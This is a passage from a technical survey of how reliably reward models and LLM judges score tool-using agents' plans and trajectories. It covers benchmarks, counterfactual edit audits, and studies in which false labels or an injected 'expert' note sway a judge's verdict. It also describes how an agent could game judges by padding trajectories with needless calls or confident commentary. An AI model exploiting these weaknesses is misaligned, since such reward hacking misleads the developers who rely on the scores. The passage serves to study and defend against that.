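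Step labels can also mislead when a developer adds them up. The agent with the lowest success rate, Qwen3-4B, had a fairly high share of correct steps because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks and so made fewer follow-on errors. Ranking agents by their share of positive steps would therefore favour giving up. Counting positive steps has the opposite fault of favouring long runs. Fan and colleagues tried both methods for choosing among eight attempts at questions from GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants. With all five judge models, choosing by share gave only about two to four more correct answers than choosing by count.

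### Whole sessions on the web

Rule-based checks of complete runs tend to be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories from four web agents working on shopping sites, forums, workplace software and the open web. Experts recorded whether each run succeeded, whether it included needless actions that could have side effects, and whether the agent got stuck in a loop. The paper compares these labels with the tasks' official rule-based checks and with 12 LLM judges.

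When a rule-based check accepted a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. But the checks accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. For example, a check might reject a run in which an agent asked to make an offer on a phone finds a valid listing that the rule's author had not thought of. A policy trained on such a rule would get no reward for this success, as with exact matching of single calls.

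The LLM judges had the opposite weakness of accepting failed runs. The most precise, based on GPT-4o, accepted 83.1% of the real successes, but 30% of the runs it accepted were failures. Lù and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4o mini detected wasteful loops and side effects. With a screenshot and a text outline of the final page, it detected only 16.8% of the loops. With neither, it detected 59.1%, perhaps because the extra material distracted it from the list of actions. Its warnings about side effects were correct only about 7% of the time.

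### Plan-RewardBench

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, return to pairs, but of whole trajectories. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has 1,171 of them. In each pair, both trajectories respond to the same user with the same tools available. The pairs fall into four families, which differ in what makes a trajectory good:

- Complex planning (484 pairs). The agent has to complete every part of a task with correct calls, and without fetching the same information twice.
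- Robust error recovery (361 pairs). A tool fails or returns nothing useful, and the agent should work out why and change something before trying again.
- Tool irrelevance or unavailability (275 pairs). No tool in the catalogue helps, so the agent should answer directly or admit that it can't do what the user wants.
- Safety refusal (51 pairs). The user asks for something harmful, sometimes after many harmless requests, and the agent should refuse before it has helped.

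The tasks come from Toucan, a dataset of agent runs with real tools. Wang and colleagues had several models attempt each task repeatedly, which produced good trajectories and natural failures. They also used rules to insert known faults, such as dropping a budget limit, swapping one entity for another or repeating a failed call unchanged. Finally, an LLM made small edits to high-scoring trajectories, changing only the agent's messages to the user and leaving the tool calls and their replies as they were. Natural runs make up 70% of the trajectories, LLM edits 22% and rule-based faults 8%. Because an LLM-edited trajectory contains the same actions as its original, comparing the two tests how well a scorer evaluates the agent's messages, not its tool calls.

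The labels also come from LLMs. A panel of judges gave each trajectory three scores from 1 to 5, and Wang and colleagues used the median. They kept a pair only if a separate side-by-side comparison confirmed which trajectory was better. Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for safety. This shows that people can agree on such pairs, but it doesn't measure whether they agree with the LLMs' labels.

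To keep scorers from succeeding through surface cues, Wang and colleagues considered length and the share of text from tools when choosing pairs. They also discarded edited trajectories whose format or length would reveal the answer. Judges saw each pair in both orders, as in TRBench-BFCL, but here the final accuracy is the average over the two orders, so guessing scores 50% for both judges and scalar models.

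The table gives the average trajectory length, including the tool catalogue, and the accuracy of three scorers. Qwen-Plus and GPT-5 are judges, and INF-ORM is a scalar model with 70 billion parameters.

| Part of the benchmark | Pairs | Tokens, better | Tokens, worse | Qwen-Plus | GPT-5 | INF-ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, single-turn, easy | 144 | 1,186 | 1,247 | 84.6% | 83.9% | 79.9% |
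| Planning, single-turn, hard | 158 | 4,340 | 4,355 | 74.7% | 62.2% | 74.1% |
| Planning, multi-turn, easy | 109 | 3,405 | 3,431 | 68.4% | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Planning, multi-turn, hard | 73 | 6,523 | 6,554 | 68.8% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| Error recovery | 361 | 4,545 | 4,462 | 73.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| No suitable tool | 275 | 1,363 | 1,358 | 63.7% | 69.7% | 66.9% |
| Safety refusal | 51 | 1,219 | 2,233 | 55.9% | 84.8% | 58.5% |

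Qwen-Plus had the best average over the seven parts, 69.96%, followed closely by several other judges and by INF-ORM at 69.21%. InternLM2-7B-Reward, the scalar model that had beaten every frontier judge on TRBench-BFCL, averaged 66.96%. Nine of the 12 judges did better, though none by more than three points. This reversal supports the suspicion that counting rules explain much of its earlier lead.

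The top eight judges' averages lie within a point and a half of each other, so their order means little. Each part has equal weight in the average, so the 51 safety pairs count as much as the 361 recovery pairs. With only 51 pairs, chance can easily move a safety score by six points, which moves the average by almost one. The differences between parts are much larger. GPT-5 had the best safety score but did no better than guessing on the hard multi-turn plans, while Qwen-Plus did far better on those plans but scored close to chance on safety.

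Better scores translated into better choices. Wang and colleagues had five scorers choose among four attempts at each task in a newer version of the Berkeley leaderboard. Choosing at random scored 49.3, the weakest judge 49.4, a Skywork scalar model 52.1 and Qwen-Plus 55.1. Always choosing the best attempt would have scored 61.5.

### Did the length control work?

In six of the seven parts, the better and worse trajectories have nearly the same average length. In the seventh, safety refusal, the better trajectories average 1,219 tokens and the worse ones 2,233. Both figures include a tool catalogue of about 619 tokens, which is identical within each pair. Without it, the averages are about 600 and 1,614, so the worse trajectories are more than two and a half times as long. This is probably because a refusal takes a few sentences, while harmful help may need a script or several tool calls.

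A scorer that always favoured the shorter trajectory might therefore do well on safety without detecting any harm, and one that favoured the longer trajectory would do badly. The scalar models scored between 49% and 59% on this part, which could mean that they don't detect harm, favour longer trajectories, or both. A preference for shorter trajectories may also explain part of GPT-5's 84.8%. In a set of 51 pairs, a few very long trajectories could account for much of the gap in average length, so the averages alone don't show how strong a cue length is.

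Length can predict which trajectory is better even when the average lengths are equal. Suppose the worse trajectory is 100 tokens longer in 80 of 100 pairs, and the better one is 400 tokens longer in the other 20. The averages are identical, but always choosing the shorter trajectory gives 80% accuracy. Reporting how often that rule is right in each part, and doing the same for the number of tool calls, would test for this directly.

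Wang and colleagues also report that scorers' accuracy is fairly stable on inputs below 4,000 tokens but drops sharply beyond 32,000, where several scorers do worse than chance. Accuracy drops most steeply for judges, probably because they have to read both trajectories at once. But the longest of the better trajectories has 17,847 tokens and the longest of the worse ones has 29,622, so only the most extreme pairs can exceed 32,000 tokens together, and the results beyond that length must come from few pairs.

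The picture for judges is milder when trajectories are grouped by number of turns. Judges averaged 60.2% on trajectories with up to five turns, 71.8% on those with 16 to 20, and 65.8% on those with more than 30. Scalar models averaged 56.8%, 64.8% and 52.0% on the same groups. The groups also differ in content, since the shortest trajectories come mostly from tasks with no suitable tool, so these differences can't all be attributed to turn count.

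### Credit for needless calls, blind retries and outdated plans

Wang and colleagues describe several recurring mistakes by the scorers. When no tool was needed, judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary calls over one that answered directly. Wang and colleagues call this "effort bias" and warn that an agent could exploit it by padding its trajectories. After a tool error, judges tended to credit any further attempt, even one that repeated the failed call with the same arguments.

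Judges also gave credit for finishing an outdated plan. If the user in the budget-review example asked halfway through to move the meeting to Monday instead of Friday, a weak judge might still prefer the agent that moved it to Friday. In the safety family, judges preferred agents that made excuses, such as lacking the tools, to agents that refused on principle. They also often overlooked a harmful final step after many helpful ones.

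These observations are qualitative, so they don't show how often scorers prefer a trajectory with a needless call, or which scorers are most prone to this. The accuracy figures for each family don't show this either, because a family contains many kinds of fault. In one printed example from the family with no suitable tool, a parent asks about a coming storm, but the agent can only search for wallpapers. Both trajectories wrongly suggest that the agent could check the weather in some other way, and the worse one also asks which weather website the parent prefers. Neither makes a tool call, so getting this pair wrong would not be evidence that a scorer favours needless calls.

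### Newer judges and the effect of the prompt

Most of these results are for models from 2025. The judges in AgentRewardBench are from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Fan and colleagues tested the newest models in any of the six benchmarks, such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Later models may well do better.

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, report scores for one later model, Qwen3.6-27B, on a related task. Their agents click and type in desktop programs instead of calling tools by name. They ran the unmodified model with two published prompts on CUARewardBench, where people have labelled good and bad steps.

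| Judge and prompt | Good steps accepted | Bad steps rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, first prompt | 95.1% | 36.6% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, second prompt | 69.8% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5, first prompt | 92.3% | 61.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5, second prompt | 64.8% | 86.0% | 74.9% |

With the first prompt, both judges lean towards approval, as the judges in AgentProcessBench do. With the second, Qwen3.6-27B is about balanced and GPT-5 leans towards rejection. The lean depends on the prompt as well as the model, so an auditor should test a judge with the exact prompt the developer will use in training. Comparing overall accuracies would not reveal the change, because they differ by only about three points.

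Shang and colleagues got better results from Qwen3.6-27B by dividing each run into subgoals and judging every action by what it did for its subgoal. Overall accuracy rose to 81.2%, and the model accepted 88.5% of good steps and rejected 73.2% of bad ones. Finding errors in complete runs remained difficult. On a second benchmark with a label for every step, this method found 57.0% of the wrong steps, but only 30.9% of the steps it flagged were wrong.

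### What accuracy leaves open

Suppose a scorer prefers Plan B, which moves the wrong meeting, to Plan A. It may have favoured Plan B for its extra calls, its mention of an email to the guests or its more confident comment. Or it may have had no such preference and missed the swapped digits in the identifier. The plans differ in all these ways, so the wrong verdict doesn't show which cue caused it, if any did.

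A correct verdict is just as ambiguous. A scorer could prefer Plan A because it compared the identifier with the earlier lookup, or because it favours short plans. In one pair printed in Plan-RewardBench, both agents solve an arithmetic task correctly, but one adds 5, 10 and 15 again after it already has the total. A scorer might reject that trajectory because it detected the repetition, or because it always prefers fewer calls. Redundant calls are among the most common faults in the benchmark's rejected planning trajectories, so a scorer that always prefers fewer calls would often give the correct verdict there. It would fail on the file-copying task, which needs the extra call.

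## Tests that change one feature and watch the score

A counterfactual audit tests whether a scorer responds to a particular feature of a plan. The auditor edits plans to change only that feature and scores each one before and after the edit. The auditor then tests whether the score differences are larger than chance would produce, correcting for the number of features tested.

### The procedure on a small example

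Suppose the user writes, "Move Thursday's budget review to Friday at 10. What will the weather in Leeds be that day?" The agent proposes three calls and adds the comment "Done."

1. `find_event(title="budget review", day="Thu")`
2. `update_event(id=$1, start="Fri 10:00", sendUpdates="all")`
3. `get_weather(city="Leeds", day="Fri")`

Here `$1` stands for the identifier that call 1 returns, so call 2 depends on call 1. Call 3 depends on neither.

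The auditor makes six edits to this plan and to seven others like it, and scores every version with a scalar reward model. The results in the table are made up.

| Edit | Should the score change? | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the argument keys in call 2 | No | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Swap calls 2 and 3 | No | +0.05 | 0.73 |
| Rename `update_event` in the catalogue and the call | No | −0.35 | 0.031 |
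| Replace "Done." with a confident comment | No | +0.40 | 0.008 |
| Change Friday to Monday in call 2 | Yes, it should fall | −1.90 | 0.008 |
| Put call 2 before call 1 | Yes, it should fall | −0.05 | 0.73 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. Say the confident comment changed the eight scores by 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4. If the comment had no effect, each change would have been just as likely to have the opposite sign. Eight changes allow $2^8 = 256$ combinations of signs, and only two of them (all positive and all negative) give an average as far from zero as the observed 0.40. The p-value is therefore 2/256, or about 0.008.

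With six independent tests at the 5% level, an auditor has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm even if no edit affects the score. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/6, the next with 0.05 × 2/6, and so on. Every edit up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit counts as a finding. Here the comment and the wrong day count as findings. Renaming comes third, and its p-value of 0.031 is above the limit of 0.025. A real audit would need far more than eight plans, since renaming moved the score nearly as much as the comment did.

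The comment result shows that the scorer relies on a spurious cue, since both versions take the same actions. The last row shows a different fault. Putting call 2 first leaves it without an identifier, yet the score changes about as much as it does for the harmless swap. An audit needs both edits that should change the score and edits that should not, because a scorer that gave every plan the same score would pass every test of the second kind.

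The last edit moves the lookup instead of deleting it, because deleting it would also shorten the plan. A scorer that favours long plans would then lower the score just because the plan was shorter.

An auditor should write down the expected direction of each change before running the test. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) registers how a model's recommendations should change before editing a patient's case. A judge then gives 1 for the correct update, 0.5 if the model acknowledges the new fact but keeps its recommendation, and 0 for no change. The paper applies the same protocol to tool-using agents. The protocol tests the agent rather than a scorer, but writing down the expected direction first works equally well for scorers.

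For a rule-based reward, the auditor can work out some of these results from the code. The reward in *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) compares the calls with the reference as an unordered collection, so reordering them can't change whether they match. This is correct when calls 2 and 3 are swapped, but wrong when calls 1 and 2 are. *Agent Seer* (2026) asks an LLM judge to score the order of calls, including how the plan handles dependencies. Such a judge could tell the two swaps apart, and the audit would show whether it does.

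LLM judges sometimes change their verdict when they receive the same prompt twice. To account for this, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, send each original prompt twice and subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change after the edit. On one of their two datasets, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts on repetition. If 12% changed after an edit, only 3 percentage points would count as the edit's effect.

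### Reward Auditor

The most developed audit of this kind, *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), is for scorers of text answers. It tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers about chat, mathematics, code and safety. It applied ten edits, five to the user's request and five to the answers, and checked whether each edit made a model less confident in the preferred answer.

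Confidence here is the Bradley-Terry probability of the preferred answer. For pair $i$, let $M_i$ be the confidence before the edit and $M'_i$ the confidence after it:

$$M_i = \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{i+}) - r(x_i, y_{i-})\big), \qquad \Delta_i = M_i - M'_i$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ is a loss of confidence. With $\bar\Delta$ as the average loss over $N$ pairs and $s$ as its standard deviation, the test statistic and the effect size are

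$$\hat t = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s/\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \hat e = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s}$$

The p-value comes from random sign flips, as in the plan example. If $c$ of $B$ flips give a statistic at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$. Zang and colleagues chose this method because a standard t-test assumes a normal distribution, and the losses often failed a test for normality. To correct for multiple tests, they use a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that sets a looser limit for a group of edits in which real effects seem common. A model fails under an edit if the loss is statistically significant and the effect size is above a margin that the user sets.

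These tests measure confidence because a count of flipped verdicts misses many losses. If an edit lowers a model's confidence from 90% to 60%, the verdict stays the same, but the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to 0.4. The smaller gap matters when the score is a training signal, and it means a smaller further change could flip the verdict. Because each pair is compared with itself before and after the edit, the test can detect a small loss that recurs across many pairs.

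Zang and colleagues report that 21 of the 26 models failed on the chat questions. In their detailed results, 22 models had a significant loss under at least one edit, and 15 had one under both an edit to the request and an edit to the answers. The number of models with a significant loss varies widely from edit to edit.

| Edit | Part edited | Models with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks or similar emphasis | Request | 2 |
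| Extra spaces around punctuation | Request | 3 |
| Random username at the end | Request | 12 |
| Random web link at the end | Request | 13 |
| Typing errors | Request | 11 |
| Longer, more detailed version | Answers | 4 |
| Markdown formatting | Answers | 9 |
| Synonyms for key words | Answers | 20 |
| Translation into another language | Answers | 22 |
| Translation, Markdown and more detail | Answers | 11 |

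InternLM2-7B-Reward, the small scalar model with the highest reported accuracy on TRBench-BFCL, had a significant loss under seven of the ten edits, so high accuracy on a set of tool-use pairs doesn't imply stable preferences elsewhere. Losses were much rarer on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. Like code, tool calls have fairly definite right answers, so models that score plans might also do better than the chat results suggest, but this audit included no plans.

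The other 22 models may still favor length, despite the low count for longer answers. The test's formal definition applies the edit to both answers, so if a model gives every longer answer an extra point, both scores rise by one and the gap stays the same. The test is also one-sided, so it doesn't count gains in confidence. Markdown, for example, made an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model markedly more confident, with an effect size of −0.49. To measure reliance on a cue, an auditor should edit one plan and compare its score with the original's, as in the example above.

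The effect size can also be misleading, because it divides the average loss by the spread of the losses. A model that lost almost exactly one percentage point on every pair would have a very large effect size, even though the loss would hardly matter. Reporting the average loss in percentage points as well would solve this.

Zang and colleagues also checked whether the audit predicts trouble in training. They took five reward models that had done well in the audit and five that had done badly, and used each to train two chat models, one on clean data and one on data that contained the edits. GPT-5 compared the two chat models' answers. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the more often the chat model trained on edited data lost, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This is encouraging, but choosing models from the two extremes tends to give a stronger correlation than using the full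 range would.

The method needs a continuous score, so it suits scalar reward models better than judges that only name a winner. The audit included some judges by using the probability they assigned to each verdict as the score. Lukassen and colleagues found similar hidden changes in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. In four of their tests, the typical model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than ten percentage points on 19% to 24% of prompts, and it flipped its verdict about as often.

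### Irrelevant labels and silent explanations

An LLM judge usually explains its verdict. Two studies attached false labels to answers to test whether these explanations reveal spurious cues. The first, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. It added a sentence about each text to the judge's prompt, for example that the text dated from 1950 or from 2025, then swapped the labels and asked the judge again.

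GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950. With the labels swapped, GPT-4o chose that answer 42% of the time, a shift of 30 percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the shift was 16 points. Attributing one answer to an expert and the other to an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. Neither judge's explanations ever mentioned a label.

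In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, a larger follow-up, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six judges with labels for date, source, education and the author's age, gender and ethnicity. The table gives the date-label results for five of them.

| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Explanations that mention the date | Shift, stories | Explanations that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
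| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on stories, 71 points, and never mentioned the date. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned it for factual answers, but they relied on it about as much as the judges that did not mention it. An explanation that leaves out a cue is therefore no evidence that the judge ignored it, and the verdict may still be biased when the explanation mentions the cue.

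Accurate explanations would mention the date only when it affected the verdict. If the label decides 30% of verdicts, about 30% of explanations should mention it, far more than GPT-4o's 0%. The shifts are net figures that compare how often the judge chose the first text under each labelling. Flips in opposite directions cancel, so the share of verdicts that changed could be higher. A date can also be relevant to a factual question, because a scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but this hardly applies to stories.

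Most of these judges are old, but Lukassen and colleagues ran similar tests on five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They counted a cue as a bias if it clearly changed at least 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. Swapping the order of the two answers, claiming that most people preferred one of them, and naming a famous model as its author no longer caused a bias in any of the five. An emotional tone still affected them, as did a fake citation added to the better answer.

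A test's result can depend on which answer the auditor adds the cue to. The typed decision models tended to penalise fake citations, so the typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. The first result alone would make the model look robust. For plans, the auditor would therefore add the confident comment to the good plan in one test and to the bad plan in another.

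A control label helps separate the effect of a cue's content from the effect of adding any text. When Lukassen and colleagues added notes about an answer's supposed author, such as "refugee", the typed decision models changed about 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. The neutral note "software engineer" changed about 4, so the effect came from adding a note rather than from the identity it named.

### Judges that can check the work themselves

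A judge with tools might resist such cues, since it can look at the database or run the tests. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B as judges. The judges received an agent's full trajectory and could inspect the environment where the agent had worked. The tasks came from five datasets covering web research, file management, databases, terminal commands and software repair, and automatic checks supplied the true outcomes.

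Each judge assessed a run three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then assessed the run three more times with one added sentence saying that a domain expert had screened the run and was confident of the opposite verdict. Every judge reversed some of its correct verdicts on every dataset, and in the worst case one judge reversed 40% of them. In one example, the agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, then failed the run and wrote that it deferred to the expert.

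Brown and colleagues used a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, to classify the reversals. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it, as in this case. The open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. The Claude judges reversed more verdicts in runs where they took more steps, but the correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.23), and harder tasks may cause both longer investigations and more doubt.

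In a separate test on Sonnet 4.6, the note had a much larger effect when worded as a claim that a fault existed than as a request to check for it. The effect was also larger when the claim was attributed to an expert rather than another LLM judge, and when it used "definitely" rather than "might". Naming a source without making a claim had about the same effect as neutral text of equal length. Moving the note from the judge's instructions to the middle of the trajectory roughly halved its effect.

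In cases like the database example, the judge already had direct evidence that settled the question, so the expert's note was a weak reason to reverse its verdict. Reversals are easier to defend in other cases, because an expert's opinion is normally good evidence. The note always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so it was false whenever that verdict was correct, but the judge had no way to detect this in advance. The design also doesn't subtract the reversals that repetition alone would produce. Taking the majority of three runs reduces these but can't remove them all.

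The same note can also correct a mistaken verdict, which makes the remedies harder to assess. The table shows how four of them affected Sonnet 4.6. Without any remedy, the note reversed 18% of correct verdicts and 30% of wrong ones.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warn the judge that stated verdicts may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
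| Require evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Add advice drawn from the judge's earlier runs | 8% | 13% |
| Review each failing verdict for evidence | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning did best against false notes but also removed more than half of the corrections. Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would face, so it may work less well against cues they didn't foresee.

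Claims about success can also come from the agent's own record. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows that changing only an agent's commentary can change a judge's verdict on the same actions.

### What makes a model choose a tool

Some of the best-controlled edits to tool names and descriptions come from studies of which tool a model chooses, not how it scores a plan. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) built ten sets of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services, and wrote 100 requests for each set. They gave each request to seven models five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once.

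An unbiased model would choose each tool a fifth of the time. Depending on the model, 25% to 37% of choices would have to move to a different tool to reach that even split. For an even split across positions in the list, 17% to 50% of choices would have to move. Models tended to favour either a particular tool or an early position, which suggests that they choose by position when no tool stands out.

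They then edited the tools' text and reran the test on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5. For Gemini, replacing all tool and parameter descriptions with random text shifted 45% of the choices, and scrambling only the most popular tool's description shifted 42%. Changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects. Familiarity from training also affected the choices. Qwen3-8B's selection rate for one tool rose from 0.6% to 12.8% after further training on 3.5 million tokens full of that tool's documentation.

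Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, changed one field at a time on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The field was the server name, the tool name, the description or the parameter schema. Their statistical model separates the effect of the field from that of position:

$$\Pr(\text{tool } i \text{ is chosen}) = \frac{e^{\beta x_i + \gamma_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j + \gamma_j}}$$

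Here $x_i$ is 1 if tool $i$ has the more common or more detailed version of the field and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the effect of that version, and $\gamma_i$ is the effect of the tool's position. Changes to the schema had the largest and most consistent effects. In a choice between two email tools, renaming the parameter `to` as `recipient_id` cut the edited tool's share of choices to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it `receiver` left the share between 35% and 51%. When two tools for placing orders differed only in their names, each of the five models chose the one listed first at least 92% of the time.

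The two studies changed different things about parameters, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. In *BiasBusters*, where parameters had the least effect, Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled only the parameter descriptions. Li, Qiao and Gao changed the parameters' names and structure. Both sets of results are consistent with models relying more on parameter names than on their descriptions.

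Some of this reliance is reasonable. The requests gave an email address, and `recipient_id` suggests that the tool takes some other identifier. When Li, Qiao and Gao gave both parameters the same description, the difference disappeared. The models also responded to real requirements. When the user asked to copy someone in and only one tool had a `cc` field, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. When that tool's `to` field was also renamed `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it only 53% to 67% of the time, so the parameter name sometimes led them to reject the only tool that could do the job.

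A scorer built on such a model may inherit these preferences, since scalar reward models start from the same kind of language model and an LLM judge may be the same model that chose the tool. But choices exaggerate small preferences. For example, a model that rated two tools at 5.1 and 5.0 and always took the higher would choose the first every time, while a scorer with the same ratings would give the first tool only a 52% chance of being preferred. Training on pairs of plans can also weaken or strengthen a preference, and so could the random tool names that IBM used in ToolRM's training data.

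Preferences between equivalent tools also needn't cause many errors when only one tool is right. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), agents succeeded on 97.9% of tasks without disturbances and 91.8% when the researchers altered the tools' interfaces. Corrupting the tools' replies lowered the rate to 45.5%.

None of these studies scored finished plans, but their materials would suit a test that does. The auditor could write two plans that differ only in which of two equivalent tools they call, and score each plan under every order of the catalogue. A consistent gap between the plans would show that the score depends on the tools' text, and a change in a plan's score when the order changes would show that it depends on position. Varying the order matters even for scalar reward models, which score each plan separately but still read the catalogue as a list.

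### When an edit changes more than it should

All of these results are valid only if the edit changed nothing except the intended feature. Auditors often ask a language model to rewrite text answers, and the rewrite may also alter their clarity or content. The score would then change for a legitimate reason, and the auditors would report a bias that doesn't exist.

Lukassen and colleagues found that rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. But that answer was better only because it was clearer and more coherent, and they acknowledge that GPT-4-Turbo's emotional rewrites may have made it less so. Some rewrites changed almost every LLM judge's choice and others almost none, which fits this explanation. Only a comparison of the same answers by people could show how much of the drop was due to tone.

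*Reward Auditor* has a similar problem with its two most damaging edits, synonyms and translation. Zang and colleagues say in one place that edits to the answers preserve the core meaning, but in another that these two change it. If these edits do change the meaning, some loss of confidence is appropriate.

Reber and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They have the language model rewrite each answer twice, first to remove the feature and then to restore it, and compare the two rewrites. Both have the side effects of rewriting, such as corrected typos, so these largely cancel. The method can't remove a side effect that comes with the feature itself. If every confident rewrite also adds a false claim about the result, the comparison can't separate the effect of confidence from that of the false claim.

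Plans are easier to edit cleanly than essays because a short program can make most of the changes, such as reordering keys, swapping calls or replacing a name everywhere. The auditor can then run both versions in a test environment to confirm that they have the same effect. Comments need more care. Adding a fixed sentence such as "I checked the result" is safer than rewriting a comment freely, but that sentence is a factual claim as well as a sign of confidence, and it is false if the agent checked nothing.

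An exact edit can still have side effects. Renaming `update_event` to `qz_17` replaces a familiar name with an odd one, and the oddness itself may change the score. The contrast between `receiver` and `recipient_id` shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. An auditor should try several new names, including ordinary ones such as `modify_meeting`, and conclude that the scorer relies on the original name only if the score falls with most of them.

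## Checking step scores against replayed actions

Edits to recorded plans show what a score depends on, but not whether high-scoring steps help the agent succeed. When a step is an action, an auditor can measure this in a test environment. The auditor restores the state just before the step, reruns the original action, lets the agent finish, and records whether it succeeds. After many repetitions, the auditor does the same with other actions in place of the original. The difference in success rates is the step's measured effect, which the auditor compares with the step's score.

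Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, defines the effect of the action $a_t$ at step $t$ as

$$A_t = p_t(a_t) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_t(a_{t,k})$$

Here $p_t(a)$ is the probability of success if the agent takes action $a$ at step $t$ and then continues with the same policy, and $a_{t,1}$ to $a_{t,4}$ are four alternative actions. The original action needs reruns too, because its recorded outcome is a single draw, and an agent that failed once might succeed in half of its reruns.

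### A high score for a step with no effect

In a made-up example, an agent moves the budget review in three steps, and a scorer gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The auditor runs the original action and four alternatives 16 times each.

| Step | Score | Success with original action | Success with alternatives | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `find_event(title="budget review", day="Thu")` | 0.6 | 14 of 16 | 40 of 64 | +25 points |
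| `get_event(id="ev_204")`, "to double-check the details" | 0.9 | 14 of 16 | 56 of 64 | 0 |
| `update_event(id="ev_204", start="Fri 10:00", sendUpdates="all")` | 0.8 | 16 of 16 | 32 of 64 | +50 points |

The double-check gets the highest score, but the agent succeeds just as often without it. A small effect is still possible, since the 95% interval for the difference in success rate runs from about −18 to +18 percentage points.

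The mismatch is a fault only if the score is meant to measure contribution. A correct step may change nothing because the agent would have succeeded anyway, so a score for correctness could reasonably mark the double-check as correct. But a developer who used the same score to choose which steps to reinforce would reward a needless call. Zhang points out that even then, a score can rank steps wrongly and still train a policy well, because adding an amount that depends only on the history before each action changes the ranking but not the expected training update.

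### The ALFWorld audit

Zhang ran this test in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean mug in the coffee machine. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The audit covers three signals that developers could use as step scores:

- **Judge scores.** Qwen2.5-72B reads the whole run and its outcome, then gives each step 1, 0 or −1.
- **Outcome-conditioned probability ratios.** The policy rereads each step with an added line that states how the run ended. The score compares the probability it now gives the action with the average over the run, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2.
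- **The policy's own confidence.** This is the average log probability of the action's tokens, without the line about the outcome.

Zhang replayed steps from 50 recorded runs. At each of the 1,768 steps, Zhang ran the original action and four alternatives three times each, which gave 15 outcomes per step. The table shows how well each signal's ranking of the steps within a run matched their ranking by measured effect.

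| Signal | Runs | Median rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge scores | 32 | 0.114 | 0.027 to 0.168 |
| Probability ratios | 37 | 0.019 | −0.109 to 0.081 |
| Confidence | 37 | −0.027 | −0.135 to 0.086 |

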